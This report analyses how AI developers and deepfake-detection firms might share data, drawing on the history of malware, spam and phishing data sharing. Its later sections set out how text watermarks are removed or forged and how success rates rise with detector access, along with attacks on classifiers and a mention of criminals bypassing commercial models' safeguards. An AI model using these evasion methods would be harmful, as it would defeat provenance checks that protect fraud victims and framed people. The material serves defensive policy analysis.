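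The same user went back to a service that had already refused to help and gave it a written account of the operation. Someone worried about being traced would not behave this way. OpenAI saw similar openness in a romance scam that probably operated from Cambodia and defrauded hundreds of people a month, where a few users who asked ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". People like this may not expect any company to report them, or may doubt that their local police would act.

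Some misusers stay with commercial services even when free models are available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese propaganda operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI blocks access from China, so they had to disguise their location, and OpenAI couldn't determine why they hadn't chosen a Chinese model. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent AI model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. This suggests that some criminals find commercial models worth the trouble. Intermediaries like Xanthorox also complicate tracing, because the developer's records might lead to the operators but not to their customers.

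Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the detection company Resemble AI, told IT Brew (2025) that people "hopping between models" after a ban make independent detection necessary. Ahmed has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is reasonable if the detector works across many generators. It supports sharing to catch fakes more than to deter people from making them.

### What nobody seems to have measured

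No published research appears to measure whether a partnership between a developer and a detection firm deters misuse. ElevenLabs hasn't published figures for misuse before and after its deal. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that count leaves out anyone who decided not to try. Trends in misuse don't settle the question either. In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers, but the increase might have been larger without bans and tracing.

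A voice-cloning company could measure part of the effect by telling a random half of its new customers that it can trace recordings to their accounts and works with banks' detection firms, then comparing how often each half misused the service. Some of any reduction in the warned group would come from people who had switched to another service. To find out how many had switched, the company would need detection firms to report which generators they found in fraudulent calls before and after it started warning all its customers. Pindrop's work on the Biden and Harris recordings suggests that firms can sometimes identify the generator, even when nobody can identify the person who used it.

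## What sharing data against spam and malware achieved

Partnerships between AI developers and detection firms are only a few years old, and the partners have published little about the results. Security companies have exchanged data on malware and spam for more than thirty years, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

In the 1980s and early 1990s, antivirus companies kept their virus samples to themselves and boasted of how many they had, according to *The Economics of Online Crime* (Moore, Clayton and Anderson, 2009). In 1993 the major companies issued a series of press releases, each claiming that competitors had overlooked some new virus, and it became clear that secrecy was damaging the whole industry. At a conference that year, antivirus researchers agreed to share samples with their competitors.

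### How VirusTotal works

VirusTotal, a service that started in 2004 and has belonged to Google since 2012, makes this exchange automatic. Anyone can upload a suspicious file. VirusTotal runs it through scanners from dozens of security companies and shows the user each scanner's verdict. The companies receive new malware samples in return.

Suppose an office's antivirus software passes an email attachment as clean, but a worker uploads it and three of 60 scanners flag it. The other 57 companies can get the file and see that three competitors consider it malicious. Their analysts can run it on an isolated computer and watch what it does. If it steals passwords, they can update their products, so that one attempted attack helps protect the customers of all 60 companies.

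This works only if enough companies contribute. The Register (2016) reports that a growing number of security start-ups were using VirusTotal's data without contributing anything. A start-up could mark a file as malicious because ten established products did, and then compete with the makers of those products for customers. In Silicon UK's *VirusTotal Policy Change Sparks Battle Between Security’s ‘Old Guard’ And New Generation*, Richard Barger of the security company ThreatConnect describes such firms as "simply piggybacking" on other companies' detections.

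In May 2016, VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* announced that scanner makers would now have to add their own scanners to the public service to get other scanners' verdicts through VirusTotal's API. New scanners would also need a certificate or an independent review that follows the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body.

The rule restricted access to verdicts but not to files. Palo Alto Networks (2016), a large security company, told its customers that the change didn't affect them because it would still receive every file and didn't depend on anyone else's verdicts. The rule therefore took little from companies that could analyse files themselves, but those that relied on competitors' verdicts had to start contributing.

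According to SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars*, the rule at first looked like a coup by older antivirus companies to shut out newer ones. But at least four of the newer companies later joined the testing organisation. VirusTotal (2017) welcomed a scanner from one newer company, SentinelOne, in March 2017. According to VirusTotal, another, Cylance, had joined by July and agreed to a review by an outside tester. The rule probably encouraged both to contribute, although neither announcement gives it as the reason.

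### Copied verdicts and planted samples

VirusTotal tells antivirus companies not to copy each other's verdicts without checking the files. An experiment that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky publicised in 2010 shows why. Krebs on Security's *Like Kaspersky, Russian Antivirus Firm Dr.Web Tested Rivals* (2015) recounts that a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 security companies had declared all ten dangerous.

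In the results, 14 companies seemed to agree. If each had wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files and judged every file independently, all 14 would almost never have flagged the same harmless file. If 13 of them had copied the first, all 14 would have flagged the same 1% of harmless files.

In August 2015, two former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company had gone on to exploit this weakness. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* reports their claim that, over about a decade, Kaspersky tricked products from Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others into treating harmless files as malware. They said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies he thought were copying his software.

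Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (2015) describes one of the alleged methods, in which Kaspersky's engineers would take an important file found on most PCs, add malicious code to it, and send the altered version anonymously to VirusTotal. Competitors' scanners would flag it. If the altered file was similar enough to the original, those scanners might then flag the original too, and delete or disable it on customers' computers.

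Kaspersky denied doing this, and its co-founder called the story "complete BS". The company told Reuters that in November 2012 an unknown party had manipulated Kaspersky itself into classifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam as malicious. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security that both companies had experimented with ways to expose firms that blindly accepted others' data. His account supports the claim that Kaspersky tested its competitors, but not that it tried to damage their customers' computers.

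The damage is also hard to estimate, because antivirus products make false detections for many reasons and companies often catch them after only a few customers have had problems. The 2010 experiment is better evidence than the allegation, because Kaspersky publicised it itself. The experiment shows that sharing verdicts can spread a single error to many products, even if nobody alters any files.

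### Confidential uploads and criminals' tests

People also share files on VirusTotal that they should have kept private. Security companies receive the uploads, and some paying customers can search and download them. An employee who wants to check a contract for viruses may therefore hand it to strangers. In June 2023 a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a customer list with about 5,600 names, including those of employees of US and German intelligence agencies. VirusTotal said it had removed the list within an hour, but it couldn't retrieve any copies that had already been downloaded.

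Malware authors use scanning services too. They can upload a new program, see which products flag it, change the code and try again until none do. On VirusTotal this is risky because every attempt gives the security companies another copy. In 2014 the researcher Brandon Dixon described watching hacking groups refine their malware on VirusTotal over many uploads.

Many criminals therefore pay for private scanning services that promise not to share anything. One of them, Scan4You, ran files through dozens of antivirus products. A customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from a US retailer. In 2018 a US court sentenced one of its operators, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison. Similar services kept operating after the case, and in May 2025 police in several countries shut down AVCheck, one of the largest.

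A service that keeps and shares uploads deters some attackers from testing on it but exposes honest users' files. Under the EU Code of Practice, AI developers' checking services are to delete uploads, which protects those users but also lets a fraudster check whether a clip still carries a watermark without leaving detection firms a copy.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance

The Cyber Threat Alliance has a stricter contribution rule than VirusTotal and applies it to a smaller group. Whitbey (2026), who helped set it up, writes in *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA* that it began in 2014 with a handshake agreement between four competitors, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec. It later became an independent nonprofit organisation. Its members exchange indicators, such as the hashes of malicious files and the network addresses attackers use, along with details like when a member first saw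 an attack and which industry it targeted.

Jenkins (2022), then the alliance's chief analytic officer, explains the rules in *Threat Intelligence Sharing in Practice*. An algorithm scores what each member submits and gives more credit for timely, detailed reports. Members that score above a threshold can see everything the others have shared. Nobody can submit anonymously, so a member that repeatedly sends bad data damages its own reputation. This makes it harder to plant false samples like those Kaspersky's former employees described.

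Palo Alto Networks' *We Can’t Do It Alone* (2023) adds that a company can't pay instead of contributing. Michael Daniel, the alliance's chief executive, told SC Media in *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar* that the alliance grades submissions weekly and could expel a free-rider, but had never had to. The threat of expulsion may be working, or companies that would rather not contribute may not join.

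Daniel's main example of success is WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017 and locked people's files for ransom. Security companies assumed that it arrived by email, and each thought it had failed to find the message until the alliance's 14 members compared notes and learned that none of them had seen one. They could then look for another route, and WannaCry turned out to spread directly between computers through a flaw in Windows.

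Daniel says this probably saved 24 to 72 hours, while Palo Alto Networks puts the saving at 24 to 48 hours per member. Both are estimates by insiders. The alliance's other figures measure activity rather than attacks stopped. Its members shared nearly 300 million indicators between February 2017 and 2022, and about 11 million a month by 2023. The alliance is still growing, and Cyber Threat Alliance (2026) announced another member in September. Members can leave at any time, so they seem to find it worth the effort.

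Even here, no member shares everything. Some customers don't allow their security company to pass on malware from their networks. Some members share an indicator only after they have seen it at several customers, so that it doesn't identify a victim. Ransomware samples are especially hard to share. Jenkins also warns that a company may not be able to use an indicator it receives, and that automated systems often ignore the details members add.

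### Blocklists, complaints and test collections for spam

Spam filtering relies on a simpler kind of sharing. Spamhaus, a nonprofit founded in 1998, publishes lists of network addresses and web domains that it links to spam. When a message arrives, the receiving mail server checks the sender's network address against the lists in a fraction of a second and can reject the message if it matches. Spamhaus decides what goes on the lists. Users don't have to contribute or judge the reliability of hundreds of other members, but they do have to trust Spamhaus.

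Companies on a widely used blocklist can lose contact with their customers overnight, and some have sued. In 2006 e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus for defamation and interfering with its business. Spamhaus, a British organisation, stopped defending the case because it didn't accept that the American court had authority over it. The court ordered it to pay $11.7 million. In 2007 an appeals court upheld the finding of liability but threw out the award and asked for better evidence of e360's losses. The lower court then awarded $27,002, which the appeals court cut to $3 in 2011.

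Spamhaus lost by default, so the courts never decided whether e360 had sent spam. The case therefore doesn't establish that a blocklist is liable for an accurate listing or an honest mistake, but it shows that listing someone can lead to five years of litigation. An organisation that kept a shared list of suspected voice-cloning fraudsters would face a similar risk, and a wrong entry about a person could do more harm than one about a mail server.

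In a complaint feedback loop, a mailbox provider tells the company that sent a message when someone marks it as spam, provided the company has signed up for reports. A newsletter service can then remove the person from the mailing list and suspend a client who attracts many complaints. The reports can also help a dishonest sender, who may remove only the people who complain and keep spamming the rest. Gmail makes this harder by giving senders the total complaint rate for each mailing without identifying the people who complained.

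Spam researchers also needed shared material for testing filters. Spam is easy to collect, but few people want to publish their genuine email. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US standards agency NIST, ran public tests of spam filters from 2005 to 2007. Its first public collection had 92,189 messages. Much of the genuine mail came from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose employees' messages a US regulator had released during an investigation.

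TREC also tested filters on private email that participants never saw. The participants sent their software to the organisers, who ran it on the messages and reported the error rates. A group of banks could test several firms' voice detectors the same way, by running them on genuine calls inside the banks' own systems and publishing each one's false positive rate.

### Phishing sites that the wrong company knew about

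The most detailed measurement of what companies lose by not sharing comes from phishing, in which criminals copy a bank's website to collect customers' passwords. Banks hire take-down companies to find these sites and get them removed. In 2008 Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton obtained lists of phishing sites from two such companies and several other sources. The take-down companies bought and gathered their own lists and didn't share them with each other.

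One of them, which the researchers call TA, worked for 54 banks. Over six months it found 9,008 sites that impersonated its clients but missed another 5,962 that its competitors knew of, or about 40% of the known sites. The table shows how long the sites stayed online.

| Who knew about the site | Number of sites | Average time online |
|---|---|---|
| Only TA | 4,118 | 17 hours |
| TA first, others later | 577 | 44 hours |
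| Others first, TA later | 4,313 | 56 hours |
| Only others | 5,962 | 112 hours |

The first row makes TA look slightly better than it was. A site that disappears within hours gives other companies little time to find it, so the sites that only TA knew about would have been short-lived anyway. But the average for all the sites that TA found first is only about 20 hours, so this effect explains little of the difference. The sites that TA never found may also have been harder to remove, in which case knowing about them would have helped less than the table suggests.

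In *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*, Clayton and Moore (2008) estimated the financial effect of sharing data from how long phishing sites stayed up. Over six months, sharing would have reduced the amount at risk from $276 million to $113 million for one take-down company's clients, and from $32 million to $28.5 million for the other's. The combined reduction is about $330 million a year, although the researchers call their model rough.

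About 98% of this benefit would have gone to the first company's clients. The second company already seemed to have the better list, so it would have given away a lot and received little. Clayton and Moore wanted the banks to force the companies to share, because the banks were paying the companies and stood to gain the most.

Eric Olson, a vice president of the take-down company Cyveillance, argued against making companies share their results in the comments on *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper. He said that finding phishing sites quickly takes heavy investment. If the best companies had to give their results to weaker competitors, he argued, they would invest in other products instead, and banks would be left with the worst suppliers.

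In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore proposed that the companies form a club, pool their lists and pay for any useful reports they received beyond the number they gave. Suppose criminals create 500 fake sites for a bank that company A protects and 500 for a bank that company B protects. A finds 400 of the fake sites for its own client, and B finds the other 100. B finds 300 of the fake sites for its own client, and A finds the other 200. B has received 200 useful reports and given 100, so it pays A an agreed fee for each of the extra 100.

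The fee would reward investment in detection, but also cheating. A company could take a site from the shared list and claim to have found it independently. Moore suggested adding a few decoy entries, since nobody could honestly discover those. One reader pointed out that a company could create phishing sites itself and collect the fee for finding them, and another that it could submit thousands of untested links in the hope that some were real. Moore conceded that a club needs a basic level of trust among its members.

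A more practical obstacle, according to a contributor from the company PhishLabs, was that many take-down companies got their data from internet providers under contracts that forbade sharing it. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reports that Moore tried and failed to persuade take-down companies to share. Evidence of a large public benefit didn't persuade the companies with the best data, which expected to lose by sharing it.

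### Sharing between different kinds of services

In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues (2016) tested a broader exchange than one among companies that all look for phishing. They combined two weeks of abuse reports from six Google services, including Gmail, YouTube and reCAPTCHA, the test that websites use to tell people from bots. The reports covered 45 million IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. The researchers then calculated how much of the abuse on each service came from addresses that another service had reported within the same 24 hours.

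On average, a service could have caught 14% of its abuse by using reports from other services, but the benefit varied widely. Such reports would have caught at most 13% of Gmail spam, while addresses that had failed the reCAPTCHA test accounted for 43% of fake account registrations.

However, blocking the reported addresses would have kept out many genuine users, since 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic. An office or a mobile network may put many people behind one address, and the owner of an infected computer is usually still using it. Thomas and colleagues estimate that blocking would have turned away 6% to 16% of genuine new users, depending on which service's reports Google used, but they describe these figures as upper bounds.

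If 1,000 of 10,000 account registrations were fake, blocking the addresses that failed reCAPTCHA would stop 430 fake accounts but could also turn away between 540 and 1,440 genuine users. Google could limit the block to addresses that fail the test more than 90% of the time, but that would stop only about 100 fake accounts. Thomas and colleagues suggest using such reports as one input to a classifier instead of blocking every address on the list.

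The reports also went out of date quickly. Two thirds of the abusive addresses were active for only one day, and the average device used 20 different addresses in two weeks. An AI developer that sent banks the network addresses of suspended accounts would face the same problem, because many of the addresses might belong to other people by the time a bank used the list.

All six services belonged to one company, so sharing data required no contracts and raised no concerns about competitors. Separate companies would face more obstacles, including different definitions of abuse. One social network may treat five new accounts from the same address as an attack, while another considers them normal for a mobile network. But companies that fight the same kind of abuse can gain more than these services did. Thomas and colleagues note that email providers have long used shared blocklists effectively.

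Even companies that track the same attackers collect different data about them. Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading commercial threat-intelligence services in 2020. For 22 hacking groups that both services said they followed, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators overlapped. Indicators that appeared in both arrived about a month later in one than in the other. Each service could apparently have learned a great deal from its competitor. But most of the customers the researchers interviewed cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time, so doubling the number of indicators might not have helped them much.

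Few studies measure whether shared data reduces harm. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016) observe in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* that sharing is widely considered important for fighting cybercrime, but that little research has quantified its benefits. The phishing study estimates what sharing would have achieved, and the Google study calculates what it could have caught, but neither compares companies before and after they started to share.

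### What carries over to AI-generated fakes

Like the take-down companies, each firm that detects cloned voices has only a partial view, because it hears only the calls its own clients receive. If a fraudster uses one cloned voice to call six banks that employ three different detection firms, none of the firms sees the whole pattern. If the firms pooled the fakes they found, they would be doing much the same as antivirus companies have done since 1993. The history of malware and phishing therefore supports sharing between detection firms more directly than sharing by AI developers.

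An anti-malware company cannot collect a new malicious program until an attacker uses it. An AI developer can produce samples from its own model before anyone misuses it, and so can any customer once the model is on sale. A detection firm is therefore unlikely to miss 40% of the popular voice generators the way TA missed 40% of the phishing sites.

Olson's objection is also weaker for a developer, which doesn't have to search for its samples, so giving them away wouldn't discourage it from searching. It applies better to a detection firm like Pindrop, which might stop collecting samples from new speech engines if it had to give them to its competitors.

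The contribution rules need some adapting. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance all have similar data to exchange, while a voice-cloning company has little use for another firm's speech samples. Reports of fraud committed with its own product would be more useful because, like a complaint feedback loop, they would help it find the accounts responsible. A developer could give samples to any firm that agrees to send such reports and to let an independent tester measure its error rates. The testing requirement resembles VirusTotal's and would show whether the samples had improved the detector.

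Sharing one malware sample can stop many attacks, because criminals often send the same file to thousands of people and a scanner can recognise every copy by its hash. Removing a phishing site protects everyone who would have visited it later. A cloned voice usually says something different on each call, so a recording of one call helps only if a classifier learns something from it that also applies to later calls. But voice samples stay useful for longer, because a generator leaves similar traces for as long as people use the same version, while most of the phishing sites were gone within days. A two-day delay would make a phishing report nearly useless but would hardly matter for training samples.

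Malware companies can also check their labels more easily than firms that detect fake voices. An analyst can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and see it encrypt the disk or send passwords to a stranger. This test often shows whether the file is malware, though some files are still hard to classify. There is no similar test for a voice recording. A bank may learn that a call was fraudulent when the real customer denies making it, but the fraudster may have used a human impersonator. If detection firms pooled suspected fakes, some of the labels would be wrong, and firms that trained on them could repeat the mistake that the German magazine exposed by flagging a genuine customer's voice as fake.

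A developer can contribute something here that detection firms can't easily produce among themselves. It could supply samples with reliable labels, and it could confirm some of the fakes in the pooled recordings by checking them against its watermarks or records.

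## Whether sharing helps attackers evade detection

Malware authors run new programs through scanning services and change them until no scanner flags them. A fraudster with access to a voice detector could test cloned voices the same way, which is the usual reason for keeping detectors closed. Putting a detector on a public website would give fraudsters that access, but giving speech samples to a detection firm would not by itself do so.

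### What each arrangement exposes

| What could leak | What an attacker gains | Does giving samples to a detection firm expose it? | Does a public checking tool expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's yes-or-no answers | Learns whether a fake would pass | No | Yes |
| Its confidence scores | Learns how close a fake came to passing | No | Only if the tool shows them |
| The classifier itself or a watermark key | Can test fakes privately, without limits | Only if the deal includes them | Only if people can download the detector |
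| Output samples | Very little | Yes | No |
| Knowledge of the signs it looks for | Can try to avoid those signs | Only if the firm reports its methods back | Partly, through repeated use |

Output samples reveal little about a detector. The 295 hours of speech that ElevenLabs gave Reality Defender show what ElevenLabs' voices sound like, which any paying customer can find out, but not which traces Reality Defender's classifier relies on or what threshold its clients use. Someone who stole the recordings could train an imitation of the classifier, but could do much the same with speech bought from ElevenLabs.

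Samples that carry a watermark are a partial exception, because a large enough collection can reveal how a weak watermark works. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested this on a text watermark that, like Claude's, depends on a secret key and the preceding few tokens. An attacker who had only collected the model's output could forge the mark in most texts when the watermark used the two preceding tokens, but at most 3% of the time when it used three.

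Customers can already collect watermarked text, so sharing it with detectors adds little to the risk that attackers will learn to evade detection. The developer can also leave the watermark out of the samples it shares. Nemecek and colleagues want audits to use matched outputs, generated with the watermark on and off. These are more sensitive because the attack that Milis and colleagues tested also compares watermarked and unwatermarked text. A developer therefore has a good reason to give large matched sets only to auditors it trusts.

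Early access could also help attackers if the model leaks. For example, fraudsters who obtained a detection firm's copy of an unreleased voice model could use it before any detector was ready for it. The developer can reduce this risk by running the model on its own servers and letting the firm send requests. It can then monitor how the firm uses the model and end access at any time.

Data can leak by accident, as happened when VirusTotal's customer list was mistakenly uploaded. Leaking ordinary voice samples would do little damage, but leaking a watermark key could be serious. The developer could use a new key for future content, but content it had already marked would still depend on the old one.

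A detection firm can also expose its detector's results to fraudsters without any developer being involved, by selling accounts to anyone with a credit card. A bank that uses the detector internally reveals much less, because a fraudster learns only whether a call succeeded, and a call can fail for many reasons. How carefully a firm chooses its customers may therefore matter more than whether it receives samples from a developer.

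### How much a public detector helps

Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured how much a public detector for text watermarks would help an attacker. They had an open-weight model answer 1,000 questions from an online collection and watermarked the answers, which averaged 360 tokens, or about 270 words. They set the detector to wrongly flag one unmarked text in 1,000 and compared attackers with four levels of access:

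- no access to the detector
- a yes-or-no answer for each text
- an overall score for each text
- a separate score for each word or part of a word

Some of the attacks were meant to remove the watermark so that AI-written text would pass as human. Others were meant to forge it in human-written text, which could make a genuine statement look AI-generated or make a developer seem responsible for a defamatory one. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a watermark based on Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal.

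| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no answers | Word-level scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewriting the whole text | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of the words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rewriting the whole text | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of the words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Word-level scores are dangerous. On a different type of watermark, access to them raised the success rate of forgery by rewriting to 78.6%. Milis and colleagues rule out releasing a detector that shows them. An overall score is nearly as risky, because an attacker can use it to estimate the word-level scores, although this takes at least twice as many queries.

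Yes-or-no answers help attackers much less. They barely help with forgery, which succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on each of the four watermarks compared. When attackers rewrote texts to remove the watermark, yes-or-no answers raised their success rate by 4 to 11 percentage points. In the 11-point case, the attacker failed to remove the watermark from 296 of 1,000 texts without a detector and from 186 with a public one, so the developer caught over a third fewer texts. The attacker also had to change the texts slightly less when the detector was available.

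But secrecy offers little protection when rewriting works so well without a detector. Success rates ranged from 70.4% to 95.2% across the four watermarks. When the researchers rewrote texts with two other freely available models, still without a detector, the success rate against one of the watermarks rose from 82% to about 99%. The detection rates Rijo reported for edited passages show that OpenAI's own text watermark is fragile too.

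These results are for text. A yes-or-no answer may help an attacker more or less with audio and image watermarks, which work differently. These watermarks can also be vulnerable without a public detector. Young and colleagues cite research that removed them almost perfectly with little loss of quality.

### Publishing one key and keeping another

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer publishes half of the watermark. The model has two keys and picks one at random for each word, so each key influences about half of the words. The developer keeps one key private and releases a detector that uses the other.

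Before a watermarked text is edited, the published and private keys give about equally strong evidence of the watermark. In the experiment, the typical watermarked text matched each key so closely that fewer than one in six million unmarked texts would match as well by chance. After an attacker with word-level scores for the published key changed 10% of the words, that key no longer gave evidence of the watermark, but the private key still gave a match that only about one in 12,600 unmarked texts would reach by chance.

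The developer can use this difference in two private checks, and an attack must get past both to succeed. The first combines the evidence from both keys, so a text can still count as watermarked after an attacker has damaged the published half. The second tests whether the two halves differ by more than chance would explain, which would suggest that someone used the public detector to alter the text.

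The next table shows the results for an attacker who could see word-level scores for the published key.

| Attack | Fooled the public detector | Got past both private checks | Success with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewriting | 100% | 63.4% | 81.7% |
| Removal by changing 10% of the words | 99.8% | 32.4% | 6.7% |
| Removal by changing 20% of the words | 99.9% | 2.9% | 26.9% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of the words | 56.3% | 18.4% | About 0% |
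| Forgery by changing 20% of the words | 99.3% | 18.8% | About 0% |

An attacker who edited heavily would have done better to ignore the public detector, because using it left a gap that the developer could recognise. But the detector helped an attacker who wanted to remove the mark with few changes, and it made forgery possible. The private checks caught most forgeries, but more than one in six succeeded.

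An attacker who knows about the private checks can do better by trying to keep the gap small. Such an attacker forged the watermark in up to 44.7% of texts and removed it by rewriting in up to 98.7%. The defence is therefore too weak to make word-level scores safe to publish, even for half of the watermark.

Private checks work better when the public detector gives only yes-or-no answers. An attacker who could change up to 40% of the words fooled the public detector with 99.1% of texts but got only 10.3% past the private checks. A more careful attacker got 68.4% past them, still less than the 75.3% for an attacker with no detector. This is good evidence for offering detection through a website that answers yes or no. Downloadable software is riskier because anyone who runs it can find the scores. The EU Code of Practice allows both.

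Splitting the watermark also makes detection less accurate. The public detector missed 9% of untouched watermarked texts, compared with 1.7% for the combined check. The difference was larger for short passages. From the first 100 tokens, or about 75 words, the public detector recognised 24.6% of texts and the combined check 57.7%. The public detector would therefore usually miss the watermark in a short scam message. The two private checks together also wrongly flag about two unmarked texts in 1,000 instead of one.

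Someone framed with a forged watermark would still depend on the developer, because the public detector would flag the text as watermarked and only the developer could run the checks that might reveal the forgery. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to trusted partners such as social media platforms, regulators and plagiarism services, which would let the person ask one of them for help instead. But each partner would then hold the private key, or at least have access to a detector that uses it.

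The experiments covered three types of watermark, including Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude. They did not include OpenAI's textGrain, which came out days before the paper. The researchers attacked their own versions of the watermarks on fairly small open-weight models, so the exact rates would probably differ for a commercial service. The large difference between yes-or-no answers and word-level scores is likely to remain, though.

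### Microsoft's advice on classifiers

This defence doesn't work for a classifier, which has no key to divide. Protecting a classifier depends more on the access rules that Young and colleagues recommend: sharing only with trusted partners, limiting queries and withholding confidence scores.

The three measures reinforce each other. A query limit slows down someone testing many versions of a fake, but it does little if that person can open 50 accounts, so the provider also needs to know who its customers are. The watermark experiments support the advice about scores, although the same percentages may not apply to classifiers.

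The case for restricting access is stronger for classifiers than for watermark detectors. A developer can publish a watermarking method and keep only the key secret, as Anthropic largely does. Someone who obtains a classifier has everything needed to study its weaknesses, and the developer has to train a new classifier to fix them because there is no key to change. Young and colleagues cite research in which sophisticated attacks often reduced the share of deepfakes a detector caught to below 70%, and sometimes to below 30%.

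Protective training, in which a detector learns from examples of attacks, makes the detector less dependent on secrecy. In the Microsoft test, it cut successful attacks on an image detector from 41% to 2%. The attacker did not know how the detector worked internally, so the result applies best to a detector whose owner has kept its inner workings private.

Young and colleagues expect protective training to stop less sophisticated attackers, but they give no comparable figure for attacks that the training left out. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) suggests that, at least for text, it matters whether the training covered an attack. A text detector trained this way resisted simple changes such as altered characters but failed on passages reworded to keep their meaning. The paper proposes a detector that converts each text to a standard form before classifying it, and that also uses the amount of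 change as evidence. This detector was considerably harder to fool.

A detection firm can do protective training with samples it has bought. A developer can make this easier, without revealing any of its secrets, by supplying enough samples to cover many voices and kinds of alteration. The firm would also have to check that the retrained detector didn't flag more genuine calls than before.

### The cost of secrecy

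Keeping a detector secret makes it harder to attack, but also harder for outsiders to check. If a developer reports that its detector wrongly flags one text in 1,000, outsiders can't tell whether that rate holds for legal documents, translated articles or writing by people who learned English as adults. Anthropic's explanation of how it marks Claude's output, for example, gives no error rates. A newspaper deciding whether to accuse someone of passing off AI-written text as their own would need those rates.

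Secrecy also prevents people from using the detector. Suppose a propaganda operation publishes 10,000 AI-written posts of about 270 words each and rewrites 1,000 of them to remove the watermark. At the rates Milis and colleagues measured for the version with two keys, a platform with private access to the full detector would recognise 8,847 of the untouched posts and 180 of the rewritten ones, or 9,027 in total. If the developer let everyone use the detector but limited it to yes-or-no answers, the operation could remove the watermark from more of the posts it rewrote. The platform would then recognise 8,918 posts, 109 fewer than before, but a second platform that previously had no access could also recognise 8,918.

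The result depends on how many people try to remove the watermark. If a public detector led the operation to rewrite half of its posts, each platform would recognise only about 5,270 posts. The first platform would catch more than 40% fewer than before, while the second would still catch many more. Milis and colleagues measured how well attackers can remove a watermark, but not how many more would try if the detector were public. Many probably wouldn't bother, just as some scammers don't hide from ChatGPT that they run scams.

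*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes a more basic problem that secrecy can't solve. Text watermarks that survive heavy editing are easier to abuse, because someone can change what a text says without removing the mark, making it appear that the developer's model wrote the new version. Signed metadata helps, but an attacker can delete it and then edit the watermarked text. This kind of abuse doesn't require a detector, and the near-zero forgery rates for attackers without one don't include it.

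Puccetti suggests a public checking service run by a trusted authority. It would resemble the joint service in the EU Code and let the companies keep their keys. The operator could also notice someone submitting hundreds of slightly different versions of the same text, which might be less obvious to any single company if the person spread the queries across several. But an attacker would learn from one query whether a text could pass every participating company's detector.

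The evidence on text supports giving the public yes-or-no answers, with limits on use, and restricting scores to people who need them for testing. OpenAI already offers public checks for images and audio but, like Anthropic, restricts checks of text. Preventing evasion is a fairly weak reason to restrict text checks, because text watermarks are so easy to remove without a detector. A better reason is the risk that people will misunderstand the results, especially for short or edited passages.

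For classifiers, independent testing is probably a better way to allow scrutiny than publication. A tester could attack a firm's detector under controlled conditions and publish how often the attacks succeeded and how often the detector flagged genuine material, while withholding the scores and the altered fakes. The firm would have to allow the tester far more queries than an ordinary customer gets. It would also have to trust the tester to protect the unpublished results, since fakes known to fool the detector would be much more useful to a fraudster than the developer's original samples.

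## Whether detectors stay independent of the developers they rely on

In January 2024, Pindrop traced the fake Biden robocall to ElevenLabs' software and published the finding, which was bad publicity for ElevenLabs. Pindrop had collected its own speech samples and apparently had no agreement with ElevenLabs to lose. A firm that relied on ElevenLabs for data might have hesitated to publish. A detector is captured when it loses its independence because it depends on a developer for data, money or access. A captured detector may still catch most fakes but stop telling the public which developer's software generated them.

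### How capture could happen

Suppose a detection firm gets a fifth of its training speech from one voice-cloning company, then finds that the company's newest model fools its detector half the time. If the firm publishes the result, banks that use other detectors can check whether they have the same problem. But the company might stop sending samples before its next launch. To avoid that, the firm may improve its detector without publishing, and those banks would never hear about the weakness.

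TechSpot, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes what ElevenLabs and Reality Defender each get from their deal but not how either could end it. Developers sometimes withdraw detection tools. OpenAI shelved its text classifier six months after releasing it, partly because it was inaccurate and people might rely on it for important decisions. Those were good reasons, but anyone who had built a procedure around the classifier lost access to it.

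A contract could also bar the firm from publishing test results without the developer's consent. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report on an unreleased model might show fraudsters which cloned voices the detector misses. But the same clause would let the developer stop the firm from publishing an embarrassing error rate. Pindrop did publish detection rates for NVIDIA's voice-cloning model, so a partnership needn't prevent publication. The final figure suited both companies, though, so we can't tell whether Pindrop could have published a bad one.

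Early access creates a similar pressure on firms that don't have it yet. If a developer picks one firm to test each new model, the other firms have a reason not to criticise the developer, because doing so could hurt their chances of being picked next.

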